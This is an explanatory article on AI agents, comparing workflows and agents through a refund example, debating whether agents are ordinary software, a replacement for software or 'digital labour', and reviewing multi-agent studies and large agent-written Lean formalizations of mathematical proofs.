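# AI agents: a new way to build software, or a replacement for human work?

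## What is an AI agent, and what is the dispute about?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out with a software tool and reads the result, until it meets a goal. Companies use agents to answer customers, write and test code, search documents and update records. Salesforce, which sells sales and customer-management software, launched a line of agents called Agentforce in September 2024, and most large software companies now sell something similar.

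People who agree on what AI agents do still disagree about how important they are. Many engineers see them as a new way to arrange familiar software. Others expect them to replace much of the software that companies now buy or write. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, calls agents "digital labor" and expects managers to oversee people and agents together. The dispute mixes two questions, how people build agents and how agents affect paid work, and answering one does not settle the other.

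### How an agent works

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what comes after the text it is given. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. By itself it can only return text, so it can describe how to refund a customer but cannot issue the refund.

Tool calls close that gap. The developer gives the model a list of tools and the details each one needs, and the model can reply with a structured message that names a tool and supplies those details. In Dex Horthy's *12 Factor Agents* (2025), for example, someone asks for a payment link for $750, and the model returns a message with the name of the payment-link tool, the amount and the customer's identifier. Ordinary code reads the message and creates the link. "The LLM decides what to do, but your code controls how it's done," Horthy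 writes (an LLM is a large language model).

An agent puts tool calls in a loop:

1. The program sends the model the goal, the list of tools and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model replies with the next action, or with a message that the work is finished.
3. Ordinary code carries out the action, for instance by looking something up in a database.
4. The program adds the result to the record and returns to the start.

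The model retains nothing between rounds, so the record must contain everything the model needs. The record must also fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Engineers usually cap the number of rounds so that an agent stops if it isn't making progress.

The word "agent" has itself caused confusion. In *Building effective agents*, a short post from December 2024, the programmer Simon Willison complained that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares their definition. His own, which Evans quotes in *Agentic Workflows*, is that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". That excludes much of what companies sell as agents. Studio Alpha's *AI Agents*, an essay from early 2026, rules out a chat window that waits for its user, a single call to a model, and any sequence of steps set in advance.

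Such a fixed sequence is called a workflow. A developer chooses the order of the steps beforehand, and a language model does some of them. The distinction between workflows and agents comes from *Building effective agents*, the guide by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang that Willison was recommending. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published it in December 2024. Schluntz and Zhang write that models and tools follow "predefined code paths" in a workflow, while in an agent the model directs its own process.

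### One refund, handled three ways

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop to say that the kettle she bought for her sister arrived cracked, her sister has thrown it away, and she would like her money back.

With ordinary code, the customer fills in a form instead of writing that message. She enters her order number and picks a reason from a menu. The program checks that she bought the kettle within thirty days and that the broken one is on its way back, then issues or refuses a refund. A programmer made every decision months earlier. Nobody planned for a kettle in a landfill, so the program refuses the refund and the customer emails a human clerk.

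A workflow can start from her message. One model call classifies it as a refund request rather than a technical question or general enquiry, an example Schluntz and Zhang also use. Another call picks out the order number. Code looks up the order and applies the thirty-day rule, and a last call drafts a polite reply. The model now makes judgements within some of the steps, but the developer still decides their order. If the developer wrote no branch for goods that cannot be returned, the customer is again refused or passed to a clerk.

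An agent receives the goal of resolving the complaint, along with tools for finding orders, reading the shop's policy, writing to the customer, paying a refund and handing the case to a person. The model might look up the order, read the policy and find a clause that lets staff accept a photograph instead of the return of a cheap item. It asks for the photograph, pays the refund when one arrives, writes a reply and ends the loop. The model chose each step after reading the previous result, without following a sequence someone had written in advance. On another day it might choose different steps, skip the photograph or refund the wrong order.

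In this last version, the developer still decides which tools the agent gets and can write a limit of $100 into the refund tool that no reply from the model can override. The software engineer Delaney, in *Agents Are Still Just Software*, recommends automatic checks or human review "before an AI refunds $1 million by accident". The designs differ in whether the developer or the model picks the next step, and a developer can give the model that choice for only part of a process. *Building an internal agent* describes such a system at one company, where engineers' scripts have the same tools as the model and call the model only where the engineers want it.

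Each design has drawbacks. Schluntz and Zhang recommend workflows for well-defined work, because they are predictable, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can list the steps in advance. They warn that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. *A more efficient use of AI* (2026) argues for a fixed program that calls a model at set points. Such a program can run on smaller, cheaper models, but "you must know what you're building before you build it".

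### Steps, tasks and jobs

Program design can be related to employment through three units of work: steps, tasks and jobs. A step is the smallest, such as finding the order or checking the date. A task is one or more steps that someone handles together, such as dealing with a refund from first message to last. A job is the set of tasks an employer gives to one worker. A clerk who handles refunds probably also calms angry callers, chases lost parcels and trains new colleagues, so a program that takes over every refund has taken over only part of the clerk's job.

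Automation means that AI completes a step and no person works on it or checks its output directly. Augmentation means that a person does the step with AI, or reviews what the AI produced. The refund agent augments a supervisor's work if the supervisor reads each case before the money goes out, and it automates the step if the shop removes the supervisor, even though its model stays the same. When several AI steps run in a row and a person checks only the last result, the steps form an AI chain.

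Verification means checking whether an agent's output is correct and good enough to use. A reviewer can easily confirm that the shop paid $40. Checking whether the customer deserved the money is harder, and may require rereading the whole case, which could take as long as handling it.

Katherine Kellogg and Rama Ramakrishnan, both of MIT's business school, think companies should move past the distinction between automation and augmentation. In MIT Sloan's *Stop debating automation vs. augmentation*, from October 2026, they write that sorting tasks into those to automate and those to augment made sense while AI helped with individual tasks, but that agents now execute entire workflows, which raises larger questions about redesigning work for growth. That may be right as advice to managers, but the distinction is still useful. Kellogg and Ramakrishnan themselves describe people supervising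 the agents, and whether someone still has to do that determines how many people a company needs.

### Agents as ordinary software

Proponents of the architecture view think agents mainly reorganise how people build and run software. Delaney says most bluntly that an agent receives a message, does some work and emits another message, which makes it a component of a distributed system, a group of computers that cooperate by exchanging messages without any of them having a view of the whole. He quotes IBM's definition of an agent as a system that autonomously does tasks for a user or another system, and remarks that a cron job, a program that runs on a timer, also fits it. Dex reached a similar opinion after talking to founders who were selling agents. He found that the good agents were "mostly just software", with model calls at a few well-chosen points. He was judging the models of early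 2025, which in his experience lost track of the task after ten or twenty rounds of the loop, so his conclusion might not hold for better models.

CIO Insights' *Agent Systems Architecture* extends the argument to business systems. A bank's model may understand a customer's request perfectly, but something else must still establish which records are authoritative, what the customer is allowed to do, which policies apply, and how to log the decision for auditors. Engineers have worked on such problems for decades, and CIO Insights says the AI industry is "rediscovering" their answers.

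The academic version of the "just software" claim is narrower and weaker. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) compare teams of agents, rather than single agents, with networks of computers. Agents in a team, like machines in a network, work from their own partial information, exchange messages, run at the same time and make mistakes. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is limited, because agents write to each other in ambiguous natural language and fail by being plausibly wrong, whereas machines typically crash. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an agent can give different outputs for the same input, and that the meaning of messages can drift over many exchanges without an obvious error in any one of them. Old engineering theory therefore needs modification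 before it applies to agents.

### Agents as the successor to software

The software revolution view holds that agents will replace much conventional software. Zhenfeng Cao, who works at an investment company in Shenzhen, stated it most clearly in *The End of Software Engineering* (Cao, 2026), first published on 4 June 2026. A week later the paper was retitled *Agentic Software*, and its main claims included "Software Redefined, Not Replaced".

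Cao defines a traditional system as a triple $(C, D, E)$ of computing resources $C$, decision rules $D$ that people wrote before the program ran, and an environment $E$ that applies the rules to inputs. An agent instead has a model $M$, a set of tools, a memory and a means of planning. At each moment $t$, the model reads the current state $s_t$ and its memory and chooses an action $a_t$, which produces the next state, $s_{t+1}$. In the kettle case, the thirty-day rule is part of $D$, but the decision to accept a photograph isn't made until the model runs. Cao sums this up by saying that the agent itself is the software, and that any code it writes along the way is disposable.

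Cao argues that the change is inevitable because systems become too complex for people to reason about. Among $n$ components, each pair may or may not interact, so there are $2^{n(n-1)/2}$ possible patterns of interaction; ten components already allow about 35 trillion. Cao says that human capacity to think about these patterns stays fixed, while the capacity of models grows with computing power. But the formula gives only an upper bound. Cao concedes that real systems do not use every pattern, and programmers divide software into modules to limit interactions. The tools in his definition, such as databases and payment systems, are also conventional software that someone must write and maintain, so his argument is stronger for decision rules than for the software underneath them.

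Dex and Cao both regard an agent as software, so their views are closer than their titles suggest. They disagree about how many of its decisions a programmer should make in advance. The engineer Osmani (2026) takes a position between theirs in *The Factory Model*, writing that coding has changed dramatically but "Software engineering, at its core, has not."

### Agents as "digital labour"

The replacement view holds that agents will do a large share of the work people are now paid for. In December 2024, Salesforce announced a new version of Agentforce as "the first digital labor platform for enterprises" (Salesforce, 2024). A month later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, predicted that the chief executives there would be the last to "manage a workforce of only human beings" (Axios, *Salesforce chief predicts today's CEOs will be the last with all-human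 workforces*, 2025). Earlier that month, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" during 2025.

Benioff defined digital labor as "computers doing the work traditionally done by human beings", according to Oman Observer's *Where human labour meets ‘digital labour’*, a reprint from The New York Times. He said of the phrase, "I think I made it up, but I'm not sure". It had already been in use for years with nearly the opposite meaning. Jen Stave of Harvard said in the same article that it used to describe people, especially gig workers, whose work depended on algorithms and platforms.

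Benioff's definition is broad enough to cover a spreadsheet, and it leaves open whether the people who did the work keep their jobs. Salesforce's statements on this point have been mixed. The 2024 announcement spoke of "augmenting teams", and Rediff's *Salesforce To Create 'Digital Labour Platforms', Not Replace Humans* (2026) reported the same message from a senior company official. Yet at Davos Benioff was considering moving support staff into sales because Agentforce had left them with less to do. In September 2026 the company introduced agents with human names and job roles, including Casey for customer help and Hunter for sales. A Salesforce manager told Tredger (2026), in *Salesforce deploys new AI agents amid rising AI adoption*, that call centres would value an agent that can "perform the role from day one". The creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code expected the job title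 of software engineer to start disappearing during 2026, according to Munis (2026), in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*.

Critics mostly attack the metaphor of agents as workers. Axios' *The AI personification trap* (2025) compared agents to typewriters and copy machines, which also took over human tasks but were not described as joining the workforce. Axios also saw a commercial motive. Business software companies typically charge for each employee who uses the product, so they lose revenue when a customer cuts staff, and selling "workers" would let them earn it back. Matthew Kropp of the Boston Consulting Group told Fortune (2026) that an AI cannot be hired, fired or held responsible: "It's just a piece of software." O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, worries that people who think of an agent as a colleague will check its work less carefully. Still,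 in a survey of 1,261 human resources and finance managers described in MIT IDE's *Adding AI to the org chart*, 31% said they already present AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said their company lists agents on its organisation chart.

None of this criticism shows that agents won't affect jobs. Axios itself calls an agent "a way to automate white-collar work", and a tool such as a typewriter can put a copyist out of work without being a colleague.

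### What would count as evidence

The architecture and software revolution views concern how people build systems, while the replacement view concerns who does the work, so someone can hold both the architecture and replacement views. They would believe that an agent is an unglamorous assembly of queues, permissions and model calls, and that it will still do most of the refund clerk's work. Benioff comes close to this position. He promotes digital labour but has dismissed the idea that agents will kill business software, telling investors in August 2026 that "Apps are not dying" (Millward, 2026, *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’*). He sells both apps and agents, so he has a commercial interest in this position.

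A useful way to test the architecture view is to check whether established engineering theory predicts how agents behave. Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of one to five agents sets of programming subtasks, varied how many subtasks had to wait for others, and compared the time saved with the limit set by distributed computing theory. The view would be much weaker if agents routinely failed in ways the theory could not predict.

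Evaluating the software revolution view requires evidence on whether companies are retiring conventional programs or connecting agents to them. It also requires evidence on whether agents can keep a large system working over months of changes, which is harder than fixing one fault. Usage figures from software vendors are ambiguous, because heavy traffic from agents may mean that an application is thriving or that it is turning into a database whose screens people no longer use.

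Test scores are only partial evidence for whether agents will replace human work. They can show that an agent finishes a task, but an employer who must pay someone to verify the result may save little. Company records of who does which steps are better evidence, as are figures on hiring, layoffs and wages if researchers can separate the effect of agents from other influences on the labour market. Even if agents greatly reduced the work needed for each refund, the number of clerks might not fall, because cheaper service may bring in more customers and complaints.

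## How do agent systems divide work into steps and run them in parallel?

Developers mostly arrange model calls in one of five patterns, which Anthropic described in its December 2024 guide, and the shop with the cracked kettle could use all five. The pattern determines which steps have to wait for others and whether a developer or a model chooses the next step.

### Five patterns

In a fixed sequence, each call works on the output of the one before. The shop might have one call draft a reply in English and a second translate it into Portuguese. A sequence suits work whose steps never change. A developer can put ordinary code between two calls, for instance to reject a draft with the wrong amount. A sequence saves no time, because each step has to wait for the previous one to finish.

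Routing starts with a model call that sorts each request and sends it to a suitable handler. In Anthropic's example, easy tasks go to its small model, Haiku, and harder ones go to the larger Sonnet. A customer asking where her parcel is would get Haiku, while a harder case, such as the woman whose kettle is in a landfill, would get Sonnet. Routing helps when the categories really need different treatment, but a message sent to the wrong handler gets the wrong treatment however good that handler is.

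Agent systems can run steps in parallel by splitting a job or repeating it. If a supplier sends a twenty-page scanned contract, twenty model calls can each read one page at the same time. To check whether a kettle in a photograph is cracked, a system can give the same photograph to three model calls and take the majority answer. If each call is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time. Voting costs three times as much as a single call, though, and helps little if all three calls misjudge the same kind of photograph.

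With an orchestrator, a model decides how to split the job after seeing it. The developer of the page reader knows beforehand that each page needs one call, but no one can plan in advance how to find out why three hundred kettles broke in one week. An orchestrator might have one agent search the supplier's batch records and another search the courier's damage reports, then combine their findings.

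In the last pattern, one model writes and another criticises the work until it passes or the attempts run out. This works best when the second model can point out exactly what is wrong. If both models miss the same kinds of error, work containing those errors will pass.

A later guide, Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents*, lists only three patterns: sequences, parallel calls and checking loops. These cover the vast majority of what Anthropic's customers run in production. The guide compares them to an assembly line, where workers make decisions at each station but someone laid out the line in advance. Orchestrators are now also a feature that users can turn on. Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* (2026) describes a setting in Anthropic's coding tool that lets a lead agent assign research, debugging and building to several other agents at once.

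### Old machinery, new decisions

Most of the techniques these patterns rely on are older than language models. When many customers write at once, the shop puts their messages in a queue, a list from which each free worker takes the next item. If a call to the payment company gets no answer, the program tries again. The first attempt may have gone through, so each refund has its own number, and the payment company ignores a request if it has already paid the refund with that number. The program also saves its state after every step, so after a crash at step 40 it repeats only that step.

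The patterns fit existing tools so easily that Spring (2025), which maintains a popular Java framework, published working code for them about a month after Anthropic's guide came out. Even the agent teams that Osmani describes coordinate through a shared task list, which marks the tasks that must wait for others, and through message inboxes, both of which are standard in distributed computing.

Agent systems differ from ordinary code in that a model chooses the steps, and this changes what a retry does. Ordinary code usually gives the same result for the same input, so running it again helps only if the network or the machine was at fault. A model may answer differently the second time, which is useful if the first answer was wrong. But if an agent crashes halfway through a task, the restarted agent may choose steps that don't fit the work already done. Developers therefore save the result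 of each completed step and give it back to the agent, so that it doesn't decide those steps again. Queue software can't catch a plausible wrong answer, though, because a refund paid for the wrong order is still recorded as a success.

### Reliability over many steps

Suppose a job takes 100 steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$, and a single failure ruins the run. If failures are independent, the run succeeds with probability $p^{100}$, which is 37% when each step is 99% reliable and 90% when each is 99.9% reliable. A model that makes a tenth as many mistakes can therefore turn a system that usually fails into one that usually works, which is one reason a modest improvement in a model can look like a sudden leap in what agents can do.

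Agents read the result of each action and often repair their own mistakes, so it is too pessimistic to assume that one error ruins the whole run. If a check catches every faulty step and the agent gets one retry, a step that is 99% reliable fails only when both attempts fail, or once in 10,000 times. A 100-step run then succeeds 99% of the time. If the check catches only nine in ten faults, the run succeeds about 90% of the time, roughly the same as with no check and steps that fail a tenth as often.

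In practice, an agent's failures can be related. An agent that misreads a refund policy at step 3 may misapply it at steps 20, 50 and 80, and may make the same mistake on a second attempt.

### The limit on parallel work

Adding workers runs into a different limit, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967. If a fraction $f$ of a job can run in parallel on $n$ agents, the job finishes faster by a factor of

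$$S(n) = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}$$

If one agent needs ten hours to do a job, and nine of those hours of work can be split evenly among several agents, ten agents can finish the job in 1.9 hours. The split work takes 54 minutes and the rest takes an hour, so the job is done 5.3 times as fast. A hundred agents would do it 9.2 times as fast, but no number of agents could do it more than ten times as fast, because the remaining hour of work can't be split.

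FormaTheoria, a system from a team based mainly at Tsinghua University, translates published mathematics into a form that a computer can check. It runs independent tasks in parallel but makes changes that could affect the whole project one at a time. On a real project, the team measured that running tasks in parallel made the work 4.2 times faster, according to Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*. By Amdahl's formula, at least 76% of that work must have been able to run in parallel.

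The formula leaves out the work of coordination. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), named after the 1975 book in which Fred Brooks argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, reports on agent teams of different sizes that built web applications. The number of tokens (fragments of text that a model reads or writes) used per agent fell until a team had about eight agents and then rose, while the team's total kept rising. This measures token use rather than speed, so a larger team might still have finished sooner.

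### One agent or several?

In June 2025 Walden Yan of Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, published a post called *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. In his example, an orchestrator building a copy of the video game Flappy Bird asks one agent for the background and another for the bird. The first produces scenery in the style of Super Mario, the second produces a bird that neither matches it nor moves like the original, and the orchestrator has to combine the mismatched parts. Yan argued that every action involves unstated decisions, and that agents working separately make those decisions differently. He recommended a single agent with one continuous record of the work, and a separate model to condense the record when it grows too long.

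Anthropic reported the opposite experience the same week. On its internal test of research questions, a lead agent with several search agents beat a single agent by about 90%, while using roughly fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to because the tasks differed. Anthropic's agents were searching different web pages and couldn't spoil each other's work, while Yan's agents were building one thing together. Anthropic itself said that most coding has fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does. Osmani favors teams for another reason, which is that an agent with a narrow assignment starts with a context free of leftovers from other tasks.

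Neither company held the amount of computing constant, so a team might have won by doing more work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave single agents and teams the same prompts and tools and matched computing budgets. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six tests, both as single agents and in four kinds of team. In the first kind, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the second, they worked under an orchestrator. In the third, they debated as equals, and in the fourth they had an orchestrator and some direct discussion. The study covered 260 combinations of model, test and arrangement.

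The table shows how often a single agent succeeded and how two kinds of team changed that rate. The changes are relative, so +81% in the first row means a rise from 35% to 63%.

| Test | One agent | Independent agents | Agents with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
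| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

Agents debating as equals did 9% better than a single agent on web research and 6% better on office tasks. Averaged over every test and every kind of team, using a team lowered performance by 0.3%.

Judging by the logs, the first and last rows seem to differ so much because the financial work could be split into independent parts and the Minecraft work could not. In the financial test, one agent could study regulatory news, another company filings and a third the effect on operations, and none needed the others' results to begin. In the Minecraft test, a single agent that had to make a stone wall looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, but only the third did anything necessary, and the messages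 between them used up the budget. Teams needed between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens to match a single agent's performance.

Kim and colleagues also found that using a team tended to lower scores once a single agent could already solve about 45% of a test. This rule is of limited use, because teams also gained little on web research and command-line tasks, where single agents solved less than 45%. Whether a task can be split into independent pieces seems to matter more. Their full formula, which includes the number of tools and the overhead of coordination, picked the best arrangement in 87% of the combinations held back for testing, but it explained only 37% of the variation in scores. Their figure that independent agents amplify errors 17-fold is an estimate from the token logs. Measured by unfinished tasks, teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents.

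The strongest models in the experiment were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025, and no team had more than four agents. The bigger limitation is the fixed budget. The experiment shows whether a team uses a given amount of computing better than one agent does, but people often run teams to use more computing and finish sooner. If the 45% rule holds, better models make teams less useful on any given test. But better models also let people attempt jobs too big for any single agent to finish in a reasonable time, and the largest of those so far have been in mathematics.

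### Two very large proofs

Mathematicians have traditionally checked proofs by reading them. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer check every step if someone first rewrites the proof with no step left out. This rewriting is called formalization, and it is very slow by hand.

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, published that September. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had five years of funding for a project to formalize the theorem. The agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. People occasionally suggested priorities, but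 the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

In the first attempts, the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that keeps a graph of every statement in the proof and the statements it depends on.

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why dividing a proof among many agents breaks down when they all fill gaps in the same set of files. A change to one file forces Lean to recheck every file that depends on it, and agents who edit the same files get in each other's way. If all changes must pass through a single queue before joining the main version, that queue limits how much adding agents can speed up the work, as Amdahl's law predicts.

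Prove2Me separates the statement of a theorem from its proof. An agent can assume three smaller statements that nobody has proved yet and use them to prove a larger one. Lean checks that the larger theorem follows if the smaller ones hold. Other agents can then work on the three statements separately, without opening the rest of the project. Nobody can edit a statement after it is posted, so the finished proofs still fit together.

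Anthropic later tried the same theorem with more agents and less structure. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers that finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens and produced a proof one-seventh as long. Each agent had its own small virtual machine, because a single shared machine had started to run out of memory, disk or processing power at about 100 agents. Instead of Prove2Me, the team used Git, the standard tool for merging programmers' work, and an ordinary database where agents claimed tasks and left notes. A grader checked every submitted proof.

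This was about nine times faster than the August run, but the extra agents don't account for all of the speedup. The model was newer, and the team began with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas, or minor theorems, from the earlier proof.

Axiom Math, a start-up, used agents to formalize a longer proof. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About a hundred mathematicians proved that the list is complete, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. In October 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a complete version of the proof in Lean. It took 24 days and 43.1 million lines of code, with engineers and mathematicians directing dozens of agents. The agents started from a blueprint of 108 milestones, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues have put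 online in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The work found 34 notable departures from the published record that had to be resolved, the most serious in the argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem.

### Why automatic checking made parallel work pay

Lean removed several of the problems that hurt the teams in Kim and colleagues' experiment. An agent can use another's theorem without reading the proof, trusting the agent that wrote it or asking questions, because Lean has already checked the proof. A statement in Lean also leaves no room for the unstated decisions that ruined Yan's game.

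Checking also keeps errors from accumulating in long runs. If agents got each of the 29,511 theorems in the Fermat proof right 99.9% of the time and nobody checked, the chance that all of them were right would be less than one in a trillion. Lean rejects faulty proofs, so other agents don't build on them. An agent then tries again, which uses more tokens.

Lean gives much less help when a statement is false. It reports that a proof has failed but not that no proof exists, so an agent could spend days trying to prove a false statement. The Claude agents therefore usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it, and Anthropic's day-by-day timeline, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, notes that they caught several false ones early. On the fourth day, an agent saw that a lemma a colleague had marked as a few days' work depended on a result that the project estimated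 would take months.

Lean also cannot check whether a statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit of machine-written mathematics in which only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful to the original. Their remedy is to have people read only the main theorem, its definitions and the chief milestones. An agent that has seen only the Lean code translates each of these back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the translation with the source. Fermat's theorem is an unusually easy case, since its statement fits on one line and a program confirmed that it matched the version in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean proofs. The classification of finite simple groups is harder to audit, because stating that the list is complete requires defining 26 exceptional groups and several infinite families.

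Checking doesn't by itself make a large team economical. Chen and colleagues report that six agents, run on consumer subscriptions costing about $400, used Prove2Me to formalize a textbook in 13 days, producing 151,000 lines. Another group had used 30,000 agent runs, at an estimated cost of $100,000, to produce 130,000 lines from a different textbook in seven days. That is a lot of extra money to save six days, although Chen and colleagues warn that the books, prices and models all differ, so the comparison can't show how much the platform contributed.

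A correct proof may also be hard to build on. Buzzard, whose own project the agents had overtaken, told The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that the result showed nothing about mathematics but a great deal about what formalization can now do. In October he and six colleagues warned against rushing to formalize everything. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, think a careless effort would probably do lasting damage. Most of the Fermat proof is machine-written and not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. Axiom's next project was a library meant for reuse, and its *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents 16 million lines on algebraic geometry that others can import into their own proofs.

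Software has a weaker version of the same advantage, because programmers can run tests. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini set 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a machine. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 in costs, they had a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system's kernel. For a while, running the agents in parallel didn't help, because building the kernel was one enormous test and every agent ran into the same bug. Carlini fixed this by compiling most of the kernel with an established compiler and only a random part with the new one, which gave each agent different bugs to find.

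Refund requests are easy to handle in parallel because one customer's case rarely depends on another's, so a shop could run a thousand refund agents at once. But no program can confirm that a customer deserved a refund the way Lean confirms a proof. If a person has to read each case, the shop can use only as many agents as its reviewers can keep up with.

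## Will agents replace conventional software or be built into it?

The agents that proved Fermat's theorem and wrote a C compiler produced code for people to keep. Cao, who makes the strongest case for the software revolution view, expects agents to discard most of the code they write. Suppose a manager at the kettle shop asks which courier broke the most parcels in March. An agent can write a twenty-line program that reads the delivery records, run it, report the answer and delete the program. Nobody has to specify a report, test it or find room for it on a screen. If the manager asks something else the next day, the agent writes a different program.

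Many companies use AI only to write ordinary programs faster, and Cao thinks they miss most of the benefit. Engineers still have to design, integrate and release each program. The program is still a fixed set of rules that someone must understand before changing it, and each change still has to go through requirements, design, coding and testing. Cao would instead have a person state the goal and its limits, let an agent plan the work and write whatever code it needs, and then have the person audit the result.

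This would also change what software companies sell. Customers once bought a licence, installed the program on their own machines and maintained it. With software as a service, or SaaS, the vendor runs the program and customers pay a subscription. Cao calls the next stage "Agent-as-a-Service", in which the vendor's agent also works out how to produce the result and the customer pays for the outcome. The shop might pay a fee for each refund request the agent settles. Cao concedes that this pricing needs careful analysis of incentives and risk. For example, a vendor paid per settled request could profit by counting requests from customers who gave up as settled.

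### Do agents scale better than hand-written rules?

Cao argues that if the capacity of models keeps growing while human capacity stays fixed, agents should come to handle tasks too complex for people to program at a realistic cost. He adds that an agent needs code only for the case it is working on, whereas a programmer has to prepare for every case.

If a refund depends on ten yes-or-no facts, there are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, combinations, and a programmer must decide the outcome of each before the first customer asks for one. But one line of code that refuses every refund after thirty days decides 512 of them. The code also gives two customers with the same facts the same answer, which an agent that reasons through each case anew might not do.

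*Software is made of information flows*, an essay that shares much of Cao's outlook, gives agents a more limited role. It predicts that they will take over higher-level work, such as tailoring tests to each new product feature, while infrastructure stays in code because tasks like saving an edit to a shared document don't require intelligence. One reader objected that software is useful because it is rigid, since no one can talk an encryption program into opening a file without the key. The reply was that the change was likely anyway, though worrying because people would understand the processes around them less well.

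The evidence that agents can already manage growing systems is mixed. Cao cites a LangChain pilot in which coordinated agents cut the time needed to find the causes of software faults by 93%, but guillermopower points out in *When the Agent Becomes the Software* that this figure comes from a blog post that describes no method or controls. Cao also reports on EvoClaw, a 2026 benchmark on which Deng and colleagues tested 12 leading models by having agents make a long series of changes to the same code. Scores fell from over 80% on isolated tasks to at most 38%, because early mistakes caused later ones and agents lost track of how the parts of the program depended on each other. Cao thinks better memory and checking will close the gap, but expects fully autonomous development to need several more years of research.

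EvoClaw is less damaging to Cao's vision than it looks, because it measures how well agents maintain long-lived code, and disposable programs need no maintenance. The result should worry people who want agents to write and maintain ordinary software. But agents may not discard as much as Cao expects. His main example of a self-improving agent, the open-source Hermes Agent, saves successful procedures as reusable "Skills" and patches them when they fail, so it builds up a library that needs maintenance.

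Human capacity also limits the work unless a program can do the checking. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that coding agents made programmers at 718 firms more productive, but that reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. Cao's own procedure ends with a human audit.

### Judgement at run time, rules at build time

Software for Days' *Software is Mostly All You Need* argues for keeping conventional code. It distinguishes build time, when someone writes or repairs a program, from run time, when the program handles real cases, and argues that agents should do most of their work at build time. At run time, it recommends using a model only for judgements that nobody can write down as rules, such as whether a handwritten letter is a B or a P, and ordinary code for the rest. The author's startup builds such systems.

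Companies have long paid people to follow rules that a computer could have followed, because programming those rules would have cost more than it saved. Software for Days predicts that coding agents will make that programming cheap, so conventional software will spread into more of the economy. This is nearly the opposite of Cao's prediction, but it could affect clerks just as much.

The essay gives a complaint handler as an example. An ordinary program fetches a complaint and makes one model call to label it as refund, fraud, shipping or other. Ordinary code does the rest. It approves a refund if the customer bought the item less than thirty days ago and the item is unopened, and otherwise passes the request to a person. It flags fraud complaints for review.

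The woman with the cracked kettle would get the right label, but her case would go to a clerk because her sister had opened the box. An agent might have found the clause about photographs. If the shop wanted the program to accept photographs too, a coding agent could add that rule and a person could approve it. The program would then treat every later customer the same way.

The example also shows that a programmer can overlook cases, since the code has no branch for shipping or other complaints and would do nothing about a lost parcel. Judgement and rules are harder to separate than they appear, too. If the customer's message is the only evidence that the item is unopened, a model has to make that judgement as well.

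The main benefit of keeping the rules in code is that people can inspect them. Software for Days prints part of a program that processes orders for medical equipment, including orders for combinations of facility and machine that may occur once a year. If someone disputes a bill and asks why a patient rented a machine instead of buying it, an engineer can trace the decision line by line. The essay says such code has 100% precision on rare cases, but that is true only if the programmer got the rule right. Even a wrong rule would fail the same way every time, which makes the error easier to find.

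Some judgements need a model only once. Stagehand, a tool for controlling web browsers, lets a developer write an instruction such as "click on the stagehand repo" and has a model find the right link while the program runs. Stagehand then saves the link's position, but outside the code that engineers review. Software for Days proposes having the model find the link at build time and write its position into an ordinary script. If the website changes and the script breaks, a coding agent rewrites it and the new version goes through review.

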